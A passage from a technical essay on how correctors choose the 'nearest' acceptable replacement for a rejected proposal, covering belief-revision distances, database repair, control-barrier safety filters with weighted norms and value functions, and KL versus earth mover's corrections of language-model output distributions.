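| B: cold, dry, windy | 0, 0, 1 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 |
| C: cold, dry, still | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 1 |

Theory A is the best of the three in the first language and the worst in the second. Both languages have three basic features and can describe all eight kinds of weather. Each language's words can also be defined using the other's. The new words may seem contrived because their definitions use the old ones, but someone who grew up with the second language could define "rainy" as "hot if and only if Minnesotan".

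The same thing can happen to the deletion plan. We can replace the backup feature with "paired", which is true if the plan both deletes and backs up, or does neither. The proposal deletes without a backup, so it isn't paired. Backing up first changes only this feature. Cancelling changes both features, because the plan stops deleting and becomes paired. Backing up while keeping the records changes only the deletion feature, since the plan is still unpaired. That plan was two changes away in the original description, but it is now one of the nearest, while cancelling no longer is.

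A measure can avoid this only by giving up all preferences among corrections. Any way of assigning the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features to the eight plans is a possible description, so for any two alternatives to the proposal, some re-description swaps their combinations and keeps the proposal's the same. A ranking that stays the same under every re-description must therefore treat all the alternatives as tied. The distance that is 0 between identical plans and 1 between different plans does this. *Lost in Translation*, by Marquis and Schwind, examines how well revision methods withstand translation between vocabularies. It finds that methods based on Hamming distance withstand the most basic kinds of translation, which rational revision methods in general may not. It also finds that Hamming-based methods are less robust than those based on the 0-or-1 distance.

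### Replies to Miller

One reply is that some features are more real than others. On this view "hot", "rainy" and "windy" match divisions in nature, while "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" do not. David Armstrong left it to developed science to discover which features are genuine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a difficulty when we don't yet know which ones are. Suppose you learn only that it is rainy, and theories A and B differ only about the rain, which A gets right. If "rainy" is a genuine feature, A must be closer to the truth than B, but you can't conclude this without knowing which features are genuine. You could assign a probability to each candidate list of genuine features and average the distances, but you would need some evidence about which list is right.

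This reply works better for actions, because the features that matter can come from the overseer's interests. The designer can ask a company about its interests, and it will care whether it can recover its records, while few companies care whether a plan is "paired". But these interests don't settle how finely to divide a feature. Deleting one table and deleting all three are both real events, so a designer who excludes every contrived feature still has to decide whether deleting all three counts as one change or three.

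In 1978 Tichý replied that the two languages don't describe the same possibilities. Cold, rainy and windy weather is one step from the truth in one language and three steps away in the other. If a possibility's position among the others is part of what it is, the two languages must be describing different possibilities. The drawback is that two groups of forecasters could have the same evidence and make what look like equivalent forecasts, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. This reply doesn't work for actions, because both descriptions of a plan lead to the same commands, which erase the same records.

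### Comparing sets of changes

Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, in *Propositional merging operators based on set-theoretic closeness*, object that a count discards information about which features changed. The alternative is to compare the sets of changes, as the earlier designer did when calling one plan nearer than another only if it made some of the other plan's changes and no additional ones. Winslett (1988) used this rule to predict the effects of actions in *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, and Alexander Borgida and Ken Satoh used the same idea of closeness.

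Comparing sets solves the problem of the three tables. Cancelling changes all three deletion features, but changing only some of them wouldn't be enough, because deleting even one table without a backup or notification breaks the rule. Cancelling therefore remains among the nearest corrections, along with backing up and notifying. However, comparing sets doesn't solve Miller's problem. In the first weather language, theory A's errors are a subset of B's, which are a subset of C's, but in the second language the order is reversed.

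Winslett acknowledges that the method is "still language-dependent" but argues that this is unlikely to matter much in practice. Her argument is more plausible for comparing sets of changes than for counting them, because programmers often split features into parts but seldom invent features like "Minnesotan".

When one correction counts as smaller than another only if its changes are a subset of the other's, many corrections can't be compared. In one of Winslett's examples, a robot moves a television off a ventilation duct and onto the floor. A birdcage stands on the other duct, and a newspaper and a magazine lie on the floor. The natural result is that everything else stays put and the room stops being stuffy. But if the newspaper somehow moves onto the empty duct, the duct stays blocked and the room stays stuffy, which avoids two changes but adds the newspaper's move. Neither set of changes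 contains the other, so both results count as minimal, as do four more in which the magazine or the birdcage moves. Counting changes would eliminate the three results where the birdcage moves, but not those where the newspaper or the magazine moves onto the duct. Winslett gets the natural result by giving priority to keeping objects where they are.

Counting can also rule out too much. In diagnosis, a fault in component *b* might explain a machine's behaviour, but so might faults in *c*, *d* and *e* together. Dalal's method reports only the explanation with one fault, while a method by Raymond Reiter reports both. If *c*, *d* and *e* share a power supply, the explanation that Dalal's method drops may be more likely. Similarly, a single decision may cancel three table deletions, even though counting treats this as three changes.

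### Giving features different weights

Dalal's approach values all features equally, which Peppas, Williams and Antoniou (2024) call a "silent assumption" and a severe restriction in *Revision Operators with Compact Representations*. In their example, a circuit has two adders and a multiplier, and multipliers are known to be less reliable. If the circuit malfunctions, Dalal's method spreads the blame equally over the three parts, but an engineer would suspect the multiplier. Their method counts changes first and breaks ties with a ranking of the features. Ranking features is much easier than ranking whole situations, because with 20 features someone has to rank 20 items instead of about a million.

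Suppose the overseer would rather change the deletion than the backup, and the backup than the notification. With the original three features, this ranking breaks the tie in favour of cancelling. If the programmer lists the three tables separately, cancelling again takes three changes. The corrector then backs up instead, because that takes fewer changes and the ranking only breaks ties.

A weighted Hamming distance adds up a weight for each changed feature, so a few important changes can outweigh many minor ones. If the deletion has a weight of 1, the backup 2 and the notification 3, cancelling the deletion is the nearest correction. If the deletion is split into one feature for each of the three tables, each with a weight of 1, cancelling has a distance of 3, and backing up, at 2, becomes nearest. Giving each table a weight of one third brings the distance for cancelling back to 1, but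 someone has to notice the split and make that adjustment.

Weights also work only if the penalty for changing one feature doesn't depend on the others. Suppose a notice's only purpose is to announce a deletion, and a new rule then forbids the deletion. Removing the notice counts as an extra change, so if it has any positive weight, the corrector keeps it and the false notice still goes out.

### Leaving unrelated matters alone

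Parikh (1999), in *Beliefs, Belief Revision, and Splitting Languages*, proposes a condition that needs no distance. If someone's beliefs divide into two groups that share no features, and new information concerns only one group, the other should stay as it is. Someone who believes that Barbara is rich and Susan is beautiful, and then finds that Susan isn't beautiful, should still believe that Barbara is rich. The two beliefs would be connected if they thought Barbara had made her money as Susan's modelling agent. Parikh proves that there is always a unique finest way to divide a set of beliefs into separate groups.

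Kourousias and Makinson (2007) report in *Parallel interpolation, splitting, and relevance in belief change* that revision methods can follow AGM and still violate this condition. *Conditionals and modularity in general logics* (2010) shows that revision based on Hamming distance satisfies it. The total count is the sum of the counts for the separate groups, so the smallest total includes no changes to a group that the news doesn't affect.

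Suppose the agent's plan also includes sending a monthly sales report, which the deletion rule doesn't mention. Parikh's condition requires the report to go out whichever correction the corrector chooses. It therefore rules out a fallback that cancels the whole plan, which the AGM postulates allowed. But it doesn't help the corrector choose between cancelling, backing up and notifying, because the rule concerns all three features.

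The condition is more demanding for actions than for beliefs. Someone can believe that Barbara is rich only if Susan is famous, which connects two features without settling either. A precise plan settles every feature separately, so each forms its own group, and the corrected plan must keep every feature that the new rule doesn't mention. If the rule forbids only the deletion, the condition requires the false notice to go out.

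Parikh describes a change of language that helps with such cases. Two children, Vikram and Uma, have gone to a movie together. If their parent's beliefs are listed as "Vikram is not home" and "Uma is not home", a parent who learns that Uma is home still believes that Vikram is out. If the beliefs are listed as "the children are together" and "Uma is not home", the parent concludes that both are home. Similarly, a designer can replace the notification feature with "the plan notifies if and only if it deletes". A corrector that cancels the deletion and keeps this feature unchanged will also cancel the notice.

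This new feature has the same logical form as "Minnesotan", so a feature that looks contrived in a description of the weather can be the right one for a plan whose steps depend on each other. *Model Transformations for Ranking Functions and Total Preorders* (2022) develops a version of Parikh's condition that also covers divisions that appear only after re-description. But no corrector can satisfy the condition for a precise plan under every list of features, because one list requires the notice to go out and another requires it not to, so the designer has to know which steps belong together.

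### Repairing databases

When stored data break a rule, the nearest repair can likewise depend on how the software counts an edit. In *Distance Semantics for Database Repair*, Arieli, Denecker and Bruynooghe give an example in which Alice is a director, Bob is an ordinary employee, and both earn 1,000. The rules say that every employee has a salary and that a director earns more than any other employee. If we count facts added and removed, it takes one change to remove Alice's directorship, make Bob a director too, or delete the fact that Bob is an employee. Giving Alice a raise takes two, because the old salary must be removed and the new one added. Arieli and colleagues also define distances that match each old fact with its altered version. Under these, the nearest repairs are to raise Alice's salary or lower Bob's.

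*Complexity of Consistent Query Answering in Databases under Cardinality-Based and Incremental Repair* (Lopatenko and Bertossi, 2016) distinguishes repairs that minimise the set of facts changed, the number of facts changed, or the changes to values within facts. Lopatenko and Bertossi note that every repair with the fewest changed facts also has a minimal set of changes, so counting can shorten the list of candidates but never lengthen it. *A logic-based framework for database repairs* (2023) also describes repairs that may only delete facts and repairs that may only add them. Applied to plans, these restrictions would separate the tied corrections, because a corrector that can only remove steps has to cancel the deletion, while one that can only add steps has to add a backup or a notification.

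Counting changes is easier to justify for some databases than for most plans. According to *Consistent query answers on numerical databases under aggregate constraints*, counting can be reasonable if the system that acquired the data made as few errors as possible. Comparing sets is more natural when there is no good hypothesis about the errors. An agent that mistypes one digit of an account number has made a similar kind of error, and the correction with the fewest changes may well recover what the agent meant. But an agent that proposes a deletion without a backup may have meant exactly that. In that case there is no correct original to recover, and making few changes is no evidence that a correction is right.

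Database software can also answer queries without choosing a repair. In *consistent query answering*, it gives only answers that hold in every minimal repair. Arieli and colleagues illustrate this with a database that contains *p* and *r* and a rule that *p* requires *q*. Adding *q* or deleting *p* repairs the database in one change, and *r* is true either way, so the software can report *r*. A corrector can sometimes treat actions similarly. All three nearest corrections of the deletion plan include the monthly report, so the agent can send it immediately. They differ on the deletion, the backup and the notification, so the corrector can hold those steps until someone chooses a correction.

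## Weights and units when actions are numbers

Many proposals consist of numbers rather than yes-or-no features. A robot controller proposes a force for each motor, and an energy manager proposes an amount of power for each building. A distance between such proposals has to compare the sizes of different changes, such as slowing down by half a metre per second and steering five degrees to the left. The usual method is to square each change and add up the squares, sometimes with a weight on each. When the numbers are probabilities, designers often use other measures, such as the KL divergence in the next section.

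### How a safety filter finds the nearest action

When a controller's command is unsafe, a safety filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the closest safe one, sometimes many times a second. Its rule has to look ahead, because by the time a drone touches a wall it is too late to change the command. Many filters therefore use a control barrier function, a number *h* that is zero or more while the system is safe and shrinks as danger approaches. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, require that

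*h*(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) *h*(current state),

where γ is above 0 and at most 1. If *h* is the distance to a wall and γ is 0.2, each step may use up at most a fifth of the remaining distance. The drone can approach quickly from far away but must slow down as it gets close. The acceptable set *S* contains the commands that meet this condition, so it changes as the drone moves.

When actions are numbers, most filters minimise the Euclidean distance to the proposed action. If the safe actions form a complicated shape, the filter may have to generate candidates and test them. For a block-stacking robot, the filter in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* draws 100 candidates from a trained policy and makes 100 more by adding random noise to the proposal. It discards those that aren't safe enough and keeps the remaining one closest to the proposal.

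No search is necessary when there is a single linear rule, *g·u* ≤ *c*. Here *u* is the list of numbers in an action, *g* is how much each number adds to the quantity that the rule limits, and *g·u* is the total. If the proposal *a* exceeds the limit by *e* = *g·a* − *c*, the nearest acceptable action is

C(a) = *a* − (*e* / *g·g*) *g*.

The formula moves the proposal straight back to the limit. Any acceptable action must lower the total by at least *e*, and moving directly against *g* does this over the shortest distance.

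Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, added this formula to a learned controller. (Gal Dalal is a different person from Mukesh Dalal, who proposed counting changes.) They first trained a neural network on random actions to predict *g*, how each part of an action would affect a quantity such as a temperature or the distance to an obstacle. The correction took three lines of code. In simulations where an object had to stay inside a region, the controller broke no constraints while learning. The formula assumes that only one limit matters at a time, which Dalal and colleagues consider reasonable for avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest.

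*Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) applies the formula to the turning forces in a robot arm's joints. It also examines the case where *g* is zero, so that no available force immediately affects the safety condition. The formula would then divide by zero, and either the condition already holds or no correction can make it hold.

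### Sharing a cut between two buildings

Suppose an AI proposes 4 units of power for one building and 3 for another, but the line that supplies both can carry only 5. The rule is *u*₁ + *u*₂ ≤ 5, so *g* is (1, 1) and the excess is 2. The Euclidean correction takes 1 unit from each building, which leaves (3, 2). It splits the cut equally because it minimises the sum of the squared changes, which is 1² + 1² = 2 for two cuts of 1 but 2² = 4 for a single cut of 2.

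A weighted norm multiplies each squared change by a weight before adding them up. With one linear rule, the change to each number is proportional to its entry in *g* divided by its weight. If the weights are 1 and 4, the first building's cut is four times the second's (1.6 and 0.4), which leaves (2.4, 2.6).

| How the corrector measures a change | First building | Second building |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal, uncorrected | 4 | 3 |
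| Euclidean distance | 3 | 2 |
| Squared changes with weights 1 and 4 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Sum of absolute changes | anything from 2 to 4 | the rest of the 5 units |
| Euclidean distance, first building in half-units | 3.6 | 1.4 |

If the corrector adds up absolute changes without squaring them, every way of splitting the 2-unit cut between the buildings, from (2, 3) to (4, 1), is equally far from the proposal. Some standard methods for linear problems search only the corners of the acceptable set, so they would take the whole cut from one building. Unequal weights would break the tie but still take the whole cut from one building, which is the first if the weights are 1 and 4.

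The last row of the table comes from a change of units. If the programmer records the first building's power in half-units, a cut of one unit becomes a change of 2, which counts as 4 when squared. This has the same effect as giving the first building a weight of 4, so it loses only 0.4 units and the second loses 1.6. The AI asks for the same power over the same line, but the second building loses 60% more than when both used the same units.

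Every correction in the table meets the rule and uses the line's full capacity. An inspector who checks only for overloading would accept all of them, although the second building could end up with 2.6 units or only 1.4. The weights determine how the cut is split between the buildings, so a designer who knows what the split should be can work backwards to the weights. If the second building is a hospital that should bear only a tenth of any cut, weights of 1 and 9 achieve this.

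These shares hold only while the line's capacity is the only limit that matters. If the line could carry just 1 unit, the weights of 1 and 4 would cut the first building's power by 4.8 units, to −0.8. A building can't use negative power, so the designer has to add a second limit that keeps each building's power at or above zero. The nearest acceptable action then becomes (0, 1), and the second building takes a third of the total cut instead of a fifth.

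### Where the weights come from

The programmer can fix the half-unit problem by measuring both buildings in the same unit, but this isn't possible when the numbers measure different kinds of thing. Some robot arms have both sliding and rotating joints, and there is no natural way to say how many radians equal a metre. Demby's, Uhlmann and DeSouza (2023) studied six such arms in *Choosing the Correct Generalized Inverse*. To move the hand, software has to work out how far to move each joint. When several combinations would work, the standard method picks the one with the smallest Euclidean length, as the power corrector does. Demby's and colleagues found that the arms behaved differently when only the units changed. Engineers sometimes add weights to balance the units, but this "just adds another level of arbitrariness".

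Demby's and colleagues discuss an alternative calculation whose results don't depend on the units. For the power line, it takes one unit from each building even if the programmer uses half-units for the first. It makes each number contribute equally to removing the excess, which is itself a decision about how to divide the cut. *A Generalized Matrix Inverse with Applications to Robotic Systems* (2018) shows that this method's results change when engineers rotate the coordinate axes. Rotation doesn't affect the standard method's results, but changing the unit of length does. Using each method for the variables that suit it avoided both problems.

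Another option is to measure each change as a share of the possible range. Kochdumper and colleagues' filter does this by rescaling each control to run from −1 to 1. Their model racecar can travel at up to 0.5 metres per second and steer up to 0.3 radians either way, so a speed change of 0.25 metres per second counts as much as a steering change of 0.3 radians, or about 17 degrees. Rescaling removes the effect of the units but makes the correction depend on the equipment's limits. If the first building could draw up to 8 units and the second only 4, their weights would be in the ratio 1 to 4, and the first building would bear four fifths of the cut just because it has a larger connection. Kochdumper and colleagues also offer a faster version that adds up absolute changes, which can produce ties like those in the power example.

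Designers can also penalise changes to the result of an action. The filter in *SQ-CBF* (2026) adds the squared changes in a robot's joint speeds to the squared changes in its hand's motion. It gives the two sums equal weight, so the choice of units again affects the correction. If the programmer measured the hand's speed in centimetres per second instead of metres per second, its squared change would count 10,000 times as much.

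Weights may even come from what is easy to compute. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, use a weight matrix *W*, which has weights for products of changes as well as for their squares. For two changes *d*₁ and *d*₂, the squared distance is

*W*₁₁*d*₁² + 2*W*₁₂*d*₁*d*₂ + *W*₂₂*d*₂².

For an aircraft, Mousavi and colleagues choose a matrix that lets the filter clip two numbers to their limits instead of solving an optimisation problem. With this matrix, a correction to the roll rate alone changes only the command to the ailerons, the flaps that roll the aircraft. With Euclidean distance, the same correction would also change the rudder command, by about a third as much. In simulation, the filter kept the aircraft within all its limits. Mousavi and colleagues chose the matrix to simplify the computation,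 though a pilot might well prefer corrections that leave the rudder alone.

### Taking the weights from a value function

A better reason to give a change a large weight is that the change does more harm. A value function, *Q*, gives the long-run worth of taking an action in the current situation, by a stated party's standards. Gros, Zanon and Bemporad (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Projection on a Safe Set*, show that even when a proposal has the highest value of all actions, the nearest safe action by Euclidean distance generally isn't the safe action with the highest value. They recommend searching for that action directly.

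Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, note that this search can be too slow for real-time control, because the value function may have several peaks among the safe actions. They still look for the action nearest the proposal, but they take the weights from the shape of the value function. At a peak, value falls in every direction, steeply in some and gently in others. The second derivatives of *Q* measure this curvature. They are negative at a peak, so Lin and Xu reverse the sign to get the weight matrix:

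*W* = −∇²*Q*(*a*).

Changes that quickly reduce value get large weights. In the power example, the weights 1 and 4 would be right if cuts of *d*₁ and *d*₂ reduced value by ½*d*₁² + 2*d*₂².

Lin and Xu prove that this correction finds the best acceptable action when *Q* is quadratic and peaks at the proposal:

1. Because *Q* is quadratic, its second-order expansion around *a* is exact: *Q*(*u*) = *Q*(*a*) + ∇*Q*(*a*)·(*u* − *a*) + ½(*u* − *a*)ᵀ∇²*Q*(*a*)(*u* − *a*).
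2. Because *Q* peaks at *a*, its slope there, ∇*Q*(*a*), is zero, so the middle term disappears.
3. Substituting −*W* for ∇²*Q*(*a*) leaves *Q*(*u*) = *Q*(*a*) − ½‖*u* − *a*‖²_W, where ‖·‖_W is the weighted distance.
4. *Q*(*a*) doesn't depend on *u*, so the acceptable action with the highest value is the one with the smallest weighted distance from *a*.

In the power example, the weighted correction (2.4, 2.6) loses 1.6 units of value, while the Euclidean correction (3, 2) loses 2.5.

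Real value functions are rarely exactly quadratic, so Lin and Xu also bound the error. They consider actions within a weighted distance *D* of the proposal and make two assumptions about them. The curvature changes by at most *L* for each unit of ordinary distance, and the value function curves downward by at least μ² in every direction. The weighted correction then falls short of the best acceptable action by at most

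*L D*³ / (3μ³).

This bound comes from adding the largest possible errors of the quadratic approximation at the two actions. Because the distance *D* is cubed, doubling it makes the bound eight times larger, so the method is most reliable for small corrections.

The same bound gives a condition that guarantees the weighted correction is at least as good as the Euclidean one. Let δ be the weighted distance from the proposal to the weighted correction, and βδ the weighted distance to the Euclidean correction, with β greater than 1. If *Q* were exactly quadratic, the weighted correction would be better by ½(β² − 1)δ². The condition is that this advantage is at least *L D*³ / (3μ³).

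For the two buildings, the advantage is 2.5 − 1.6 = 0.9. Suppose μ is 1 and *D* is √5, just far enough to include the Euclidean correction. The guarantee then holds if *L*, the most the curvature can change per unit of power, is at most about 0.24. If the curvature changes faster, the weighted correction may still be better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Designers usually have to learn the value function from data, which adds a possible loss of *G*√(2ρ)*D*/μ². Here ρ is the largest error in the weight matrix and *G* is the steepest slope of the true value function. Because of the square root, ρ has to fall to a quarter of its value to halve this loss. Lin and Xu train their value function with penalties that favour strong, slowly changing curvature. These penalties can make the learned function satisfy the two assumptions, but no penalty on the learned function can ensure that the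 true function satisfies them, as the theorem requires.

Lin and Xu tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone that had to follow a path around an obstacle. Both corrections avoided the obstacle, but the weighted one stayed closer to the path near it and lost less value, while taking a similar time to compute. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they present the results as plots and give no averages over many flights.

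### Safety doesn't depend on the weights

Lin and Xu point out that changing the weights doesn't affect the safety guarantee. The corrector always returns an action from *S*, and every action in *S* leads to a safe state. The same is true at the next step, so the system stays safe even if the weights are badly wrong. This argument doesn't fully cover their simulated filter, which could relax its constraint slightly.

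The argument also assumes that *S* is never empty. Mousavi and colleagues show that whether an acceptable action exists in a given state depends on the constraints, not on the proposal or the weights. In one of their examples, the safety condition requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, but the motor can supply only 2, so no choice of weights could help in that state. But weights influence which states the system reaches, so a poor choice might lead it into such a state unless the designer has proved that this can't happen.

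A designer with such a proof can change the weights without proving safety again. But the designer can't use the proof to detect bad weights, because it would also hold for a filter that always took power from the hospital.

### Small corrections can add up

Even with the right weights, making the smallest correction at each step may not keep the total correction small. It can also leave a controller stuck, as a later section explains. Autenrieb and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how much correction each state would require later, and used the estimate to choose the current command. In simulated quadrotor flights past two obstacles from 100 starting points, the total squared correction averaged 101.3, compared with 200.5 for an ordinary filter. A filter that planned 15 steps ahead averaged 83.8 but took more than seven times as long to compute each command.

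On one flight, the controller's first command was safe, so the ordinary filter left it alone. The new filter changed it slightly to avoid larger corrections near the obstacles. This breaks Vacuity, the postulate that a corrector should leave acceptable proposals unchanged. Vacuity would still hold if the proposal were the whole flight, because some later commands were unsafe. Designers therefore need to decide whether a corrector should stay close to each command or to the whole plan.

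### Whose value function is it?

In Lin and Xu's method, the proposed action maximises *Q*, so *Q* measures what the proposer is trying to achieve. Their correction therefore minimises the proposer's loss, which is what an overseer wants if the AI's goals are right except that they leave out the safety rule. But if the AI's reward penalises shortages in the second building four times as heavily because its tenants pay more, the weighted correction will protect that building even if the first one is the hospital.

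Staying close to a proposal is easier to justify when the filter serves the person who made the proposal. The motorsport filter in *Safety with Agency* (2025) makes minimal changes to a human driver's actions without explicitly modeling the driver's intentions. Drivers have their own reasons for taking a corner in a certain way, and a small correction respects their choice. Staying close to an AI's proposal can be justified in the same way only if there is reason to think the proposal reflects what the overseer wants.

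This objection can still apply to ordinary filters, even though *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) proves that a standard filter maximises a certain long-run objective. "Inverse optimal" means that the mathematicians started with the filter and then found an objective that it maximises, so the overseer may have no interest in that objective.

### When the overseer wants something else

Using the overseer's value function to set the weights isn't enough if the overseer would have preferred a different action from the start. Suppose the overseer's value function, *V*, is quadratic with weight matrix *W*, but has a slope *p* at the proposal instead of a peak:

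*V*(*u*) = *V*(*a*) + *p*·(*u* − *a*) − ½‖*u* − *a*‖²_W.

If *p* isn't zero, the overseer would like to change the proposal even if there were no safety rule. To find the overseer's favourite action, we complete the square. Setting *b* = *a* + *W*⁻¹*p* gives

*V*(*u*) = *V*(*b*) − ½‖*u* − *b*‖²_W.

The best acceptable action is therefore the one nearest to *b*, the overseer's optimum, so measuring distance from *a* is wrong even with the right weights.

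In the power example, suppose the overseer wants (1, 4) and cares equally about changes to either building. This uses exactly 5 units, so it is acceptable and is the best action. The AI proposes (4, 3), which the Euclidean corrector changes to (3, 2). By the overseer's standards, the proposal is worth 5 less than (1, 4), and the corrected action is still worth 4 less. The correction prevents the overload but recovers only a fifth of the lost value.

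Adjusting the two weights can't solve this, because with positive weights the correction always cuts power to both buildings, while the overseer wants the second building to get more. A full weight matrix with *W*₁₁ = 1, *W*₁₂ = 2 and *W*₂₂ = 5 does correct (4, 3) to (1, 4). But the same matrix corrects (5, 2) to (2, 3), and the corrector leaves (2, 2) unchanged because it is already acceptable, so no fixed set of weights can make up for not knowing what the overseer wants.

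The proposal doesn't have to match the overseer's optimum. An overseer who wants (5, 4) would also have to settle for (3, 2), the nearest acceptable action to both (5, 4) and (4, 3). This action aliasing helps here because the AI and the overseer disagree only about how far to exceed the limit.

If designers know the overseer's value function, they can use it to choose the action and ignore the proposal. Alipour Shahraki and Lessard (2026), in *Constrained Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems via Approximate HJB*, choose commands with an approximate value function for the task and enforce safety as a hard constraint. When Autenrieb and colleagues implemented this method for comparison, they found the command that the value function favoured and then moved it to the nearest safe one, so they corrected from *b* instead of *a*. The method reduced the total correction by only about 6%, but it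 isn't designed to stay close to the original controller.

Correcting the AI's proposal makes more sense when designers don't fully know what the overseer wants and the proposal is evidence about it. If *V* is quadratic and the weights are known, the acceptable action with the highest expected value is the one nearest to the average of the possible optima. Suppose the overseer is equally likely to want the AI's proposal of (4, 3) or the usual allocation of (1, 4). The average is (2.5, 3.5), and the nearest acceptable action is (2, 3). A corrector that measures only from (4, 3) treats the AI's proposal as the best available estimate of what the overseer wants and ignores the usual allocation.

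## Distances between probability distributions and texts

A language model assigns a probability to every possible reply, and software then draws one of them. A corrector can edit the drawn reply, which requires a distance between texts, or change the probabilities before the draw, which requires a distance between distributions.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller to take. The chatbot recommends a dangerous dose with probability 0.70 (the unsafe reply) and the highest permitted dose without a warning with probability 0.20 (the borderline reply). It gives the usual dose with a warning with probability 0.08 (the good reply) and refuses with probability 0.02. The rules forbid only the unsafe reply, so the corrector has to move its 0.70 probability to the other three replies.

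### Conditioning as the nearest correction

The usual measure here is KL divergence, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. If *a* is the proposed distribution and *p* is a possible replacement, then

KL(*p*‖*a*) = Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*) / *a*(*y*)),

where the sum runs over all replies *y*. It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric and doesn't obey the triangle inequality, but a corrector needs neither property.

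By this measure, *a* conditioned on acceptability is the closest distribution to *a* that gives unacceptable replies zero probability. Conditioning sets the probabilities of unacceptable replies to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to 1. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof. Let *Z* be the total probability of acceptable replies under *a*, and let *g* be the conditioned distribution, so that *g*(*y*) = *a*(*y*)/*Z* for every acceptable reply *y*.

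1. Take any *p* that gives weight only to acceptable replies. For those replies *a*(*y*) = *Z g*(*y*), so log(*p*(*y*)/*a*(*y*)) = log(*p*(*y*)/*g*(*y*)) − log *Z*.
2. Averaging over *p* gives KL(*p*‖*a*) = KL(*p*‖*g*) − log *Z*.
3. The term −log *Z* is the same for every *p*, and KL(*p*‖*g*) is zero only when *p* = *g*. So *g* is the unique closest distribution.

In the painkiller example, *Z* is 0.30. Dividing by it gives 0.667 for the borderline reply, 0.267 for the good one and 0.067 for the refusal.

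*I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (Csiszar, 1975) treats this kind of minimisation as a projection onto a convex set, and mathematicians now call the result the I-projection. Markgraf and colleagues had to assume that the acceptable set was convex to rule out ties between single actions. The set of distributions that avoid unsafe replies is already convex, because a mixture of any two of them also avoids unsafe replies. The method fails only if the model gives acceptable replies no probability, since *Z* is then zero.

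The order of the two distributions matters because KL divergence is infinite whenever the first gives weight to something that the second rules out (*An iterative procedure for statistical calibration*, 2026). The reversed divergence, KL(*a*‖*p*), contains the term 0.70 log(0.70/0) for the unsafe reply, so all acceptable distributions tie at an infinite distance from the proposal. If the rules allowed the unsafe reply a tiny probability ε, the reversed divergence would be finite. The distribution that minimizes it would give the unsafe reply probability ε and divide the rest in the same proportions as conditioning.

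A program can condition a model without calculating any probabilities by drawing replies until one is acceptable. When *Z* is 0.30, this takes 3.3 draws on average. The KL divergence from the proposal to the conditioned distribution, −log *Z*, is the logarithm of this average, so larger corrections take more draws.

Conditioning also avoids a problem with chains of filters. In the earlier dial example, applying a loose filter before a strict one changed the final setting. Conditioning on the loose rule and then the strict one gives the same distribution as conditioning on the strict rule alone.

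### Moving probability to the nearest reply

KL divergence ignores what the replies contain, so a borderline reply that resembles the unsafe one counts the same as a refusal that doesn't. Earth mover's distance takes their content into account. It treats probability as piles of earth and measures the least work needed to turn one set of piles into another, where work is the amount moved times the distance it travels.

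Suppose the borderline reply is at distance 1 from the unsafe one, the good reply at 2 and the refusal at 3. The smallest correction then moves all 0.70 of the unsafe reply's probability to the borderline reply, because that reply is the closest.

| Distribution | Unsafe | Borderline | Good | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The proposal | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Nearest by KL divergence | 0 | 0.667 | 0.267 | 0.067 |
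| Nearest by earth mover's distance | 0 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

Each correction changes the proposal least by its own measure. The KL divergence from the proposal, using natural logarithms, is 1.20 for conditioning and 1.35 for the earth mover's correction. The earth mover's distance from the proposal is 0.98 for conditioning and 0.70 for the earth mover's correction.

Leaving acceptable replies unchanged and editing each unsafe one into the nearest acceptable reply produces the acceptable distribution closest to the original in earth mover's distance. In practice, choosing between these two distances means choosing whether to redraw unsafe replies or edit them.

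Conditioning preserves the ratios between acceptable replies, so the borderline reply is still 2.5 times as probable as the good one. Kim and colleagues see this as a way to protect the model's knowledge. If a model is 100 times as likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America as in Africa, and both sentences are acceptable, conditioning keeps that ratio. The earth mover's correction instead leaves the probabilities of the good reply and the refusal unchanged, and it preserves as much of each unsafe reply as it can.

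Conditioning suits an overseer who trusts the model's preferences among acceptable replies and thinks an unsafe reply gives no information about what should replace it, while the earth mover's correction suits one who thinks the unsafe reply was nearly right. In the painkiller example neither judgment looks sound, since both corrections make the borderline reply the most likely one. A prompt that has led the model to favour dangerous doses has probably also led it to favour the highest permitted dose over the usual one, and conditioning keeps that preference.

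If the overseer also forbids the borderline reply, conditioning assigns probability 0.80 to the good reply and 0.20 to the refusal. The earth mover's correction assigns them 0.98 and 0.02 if the good reply is nearer than the refusal to both forbidden replies. The two methods then differ mainly in how often the chatbot refuses, and whether a refusal is better than a partial answer is a separate question.

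Earth mover's distance is only as informative as the distance between replies that the designer supplies. If all different replies are equally far apart, all corrections that move only the 0.70 probability of unsafe replies are equally far from the original distribution. These include conditioning, the correction in the table's last row, and a rule that turns every unsafe reply into a refusal.

### Blocking tokens one at a time

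Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and much software enforces rules token by token. Before each token, the software sets the probability of any token that can't lead to an acceptable text to zero, scales up the remaining probabilities and draws a token. This is fast, and every finished text satisfies the rule, but it isn't the same as conditioning the model's distribution on the rule.

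Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A, the model reaches an acceptable ending only 1% of the time, and after B it always does. Both tokens can lead to an acceptable ending, so the software blocks neither, and 90% of texts start with A. The software then forces each of those texts into one of the rare acceptable endings. Under conditioning, A's share is

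(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 1) = 0.009 / 0.109 ≈ 0.08.

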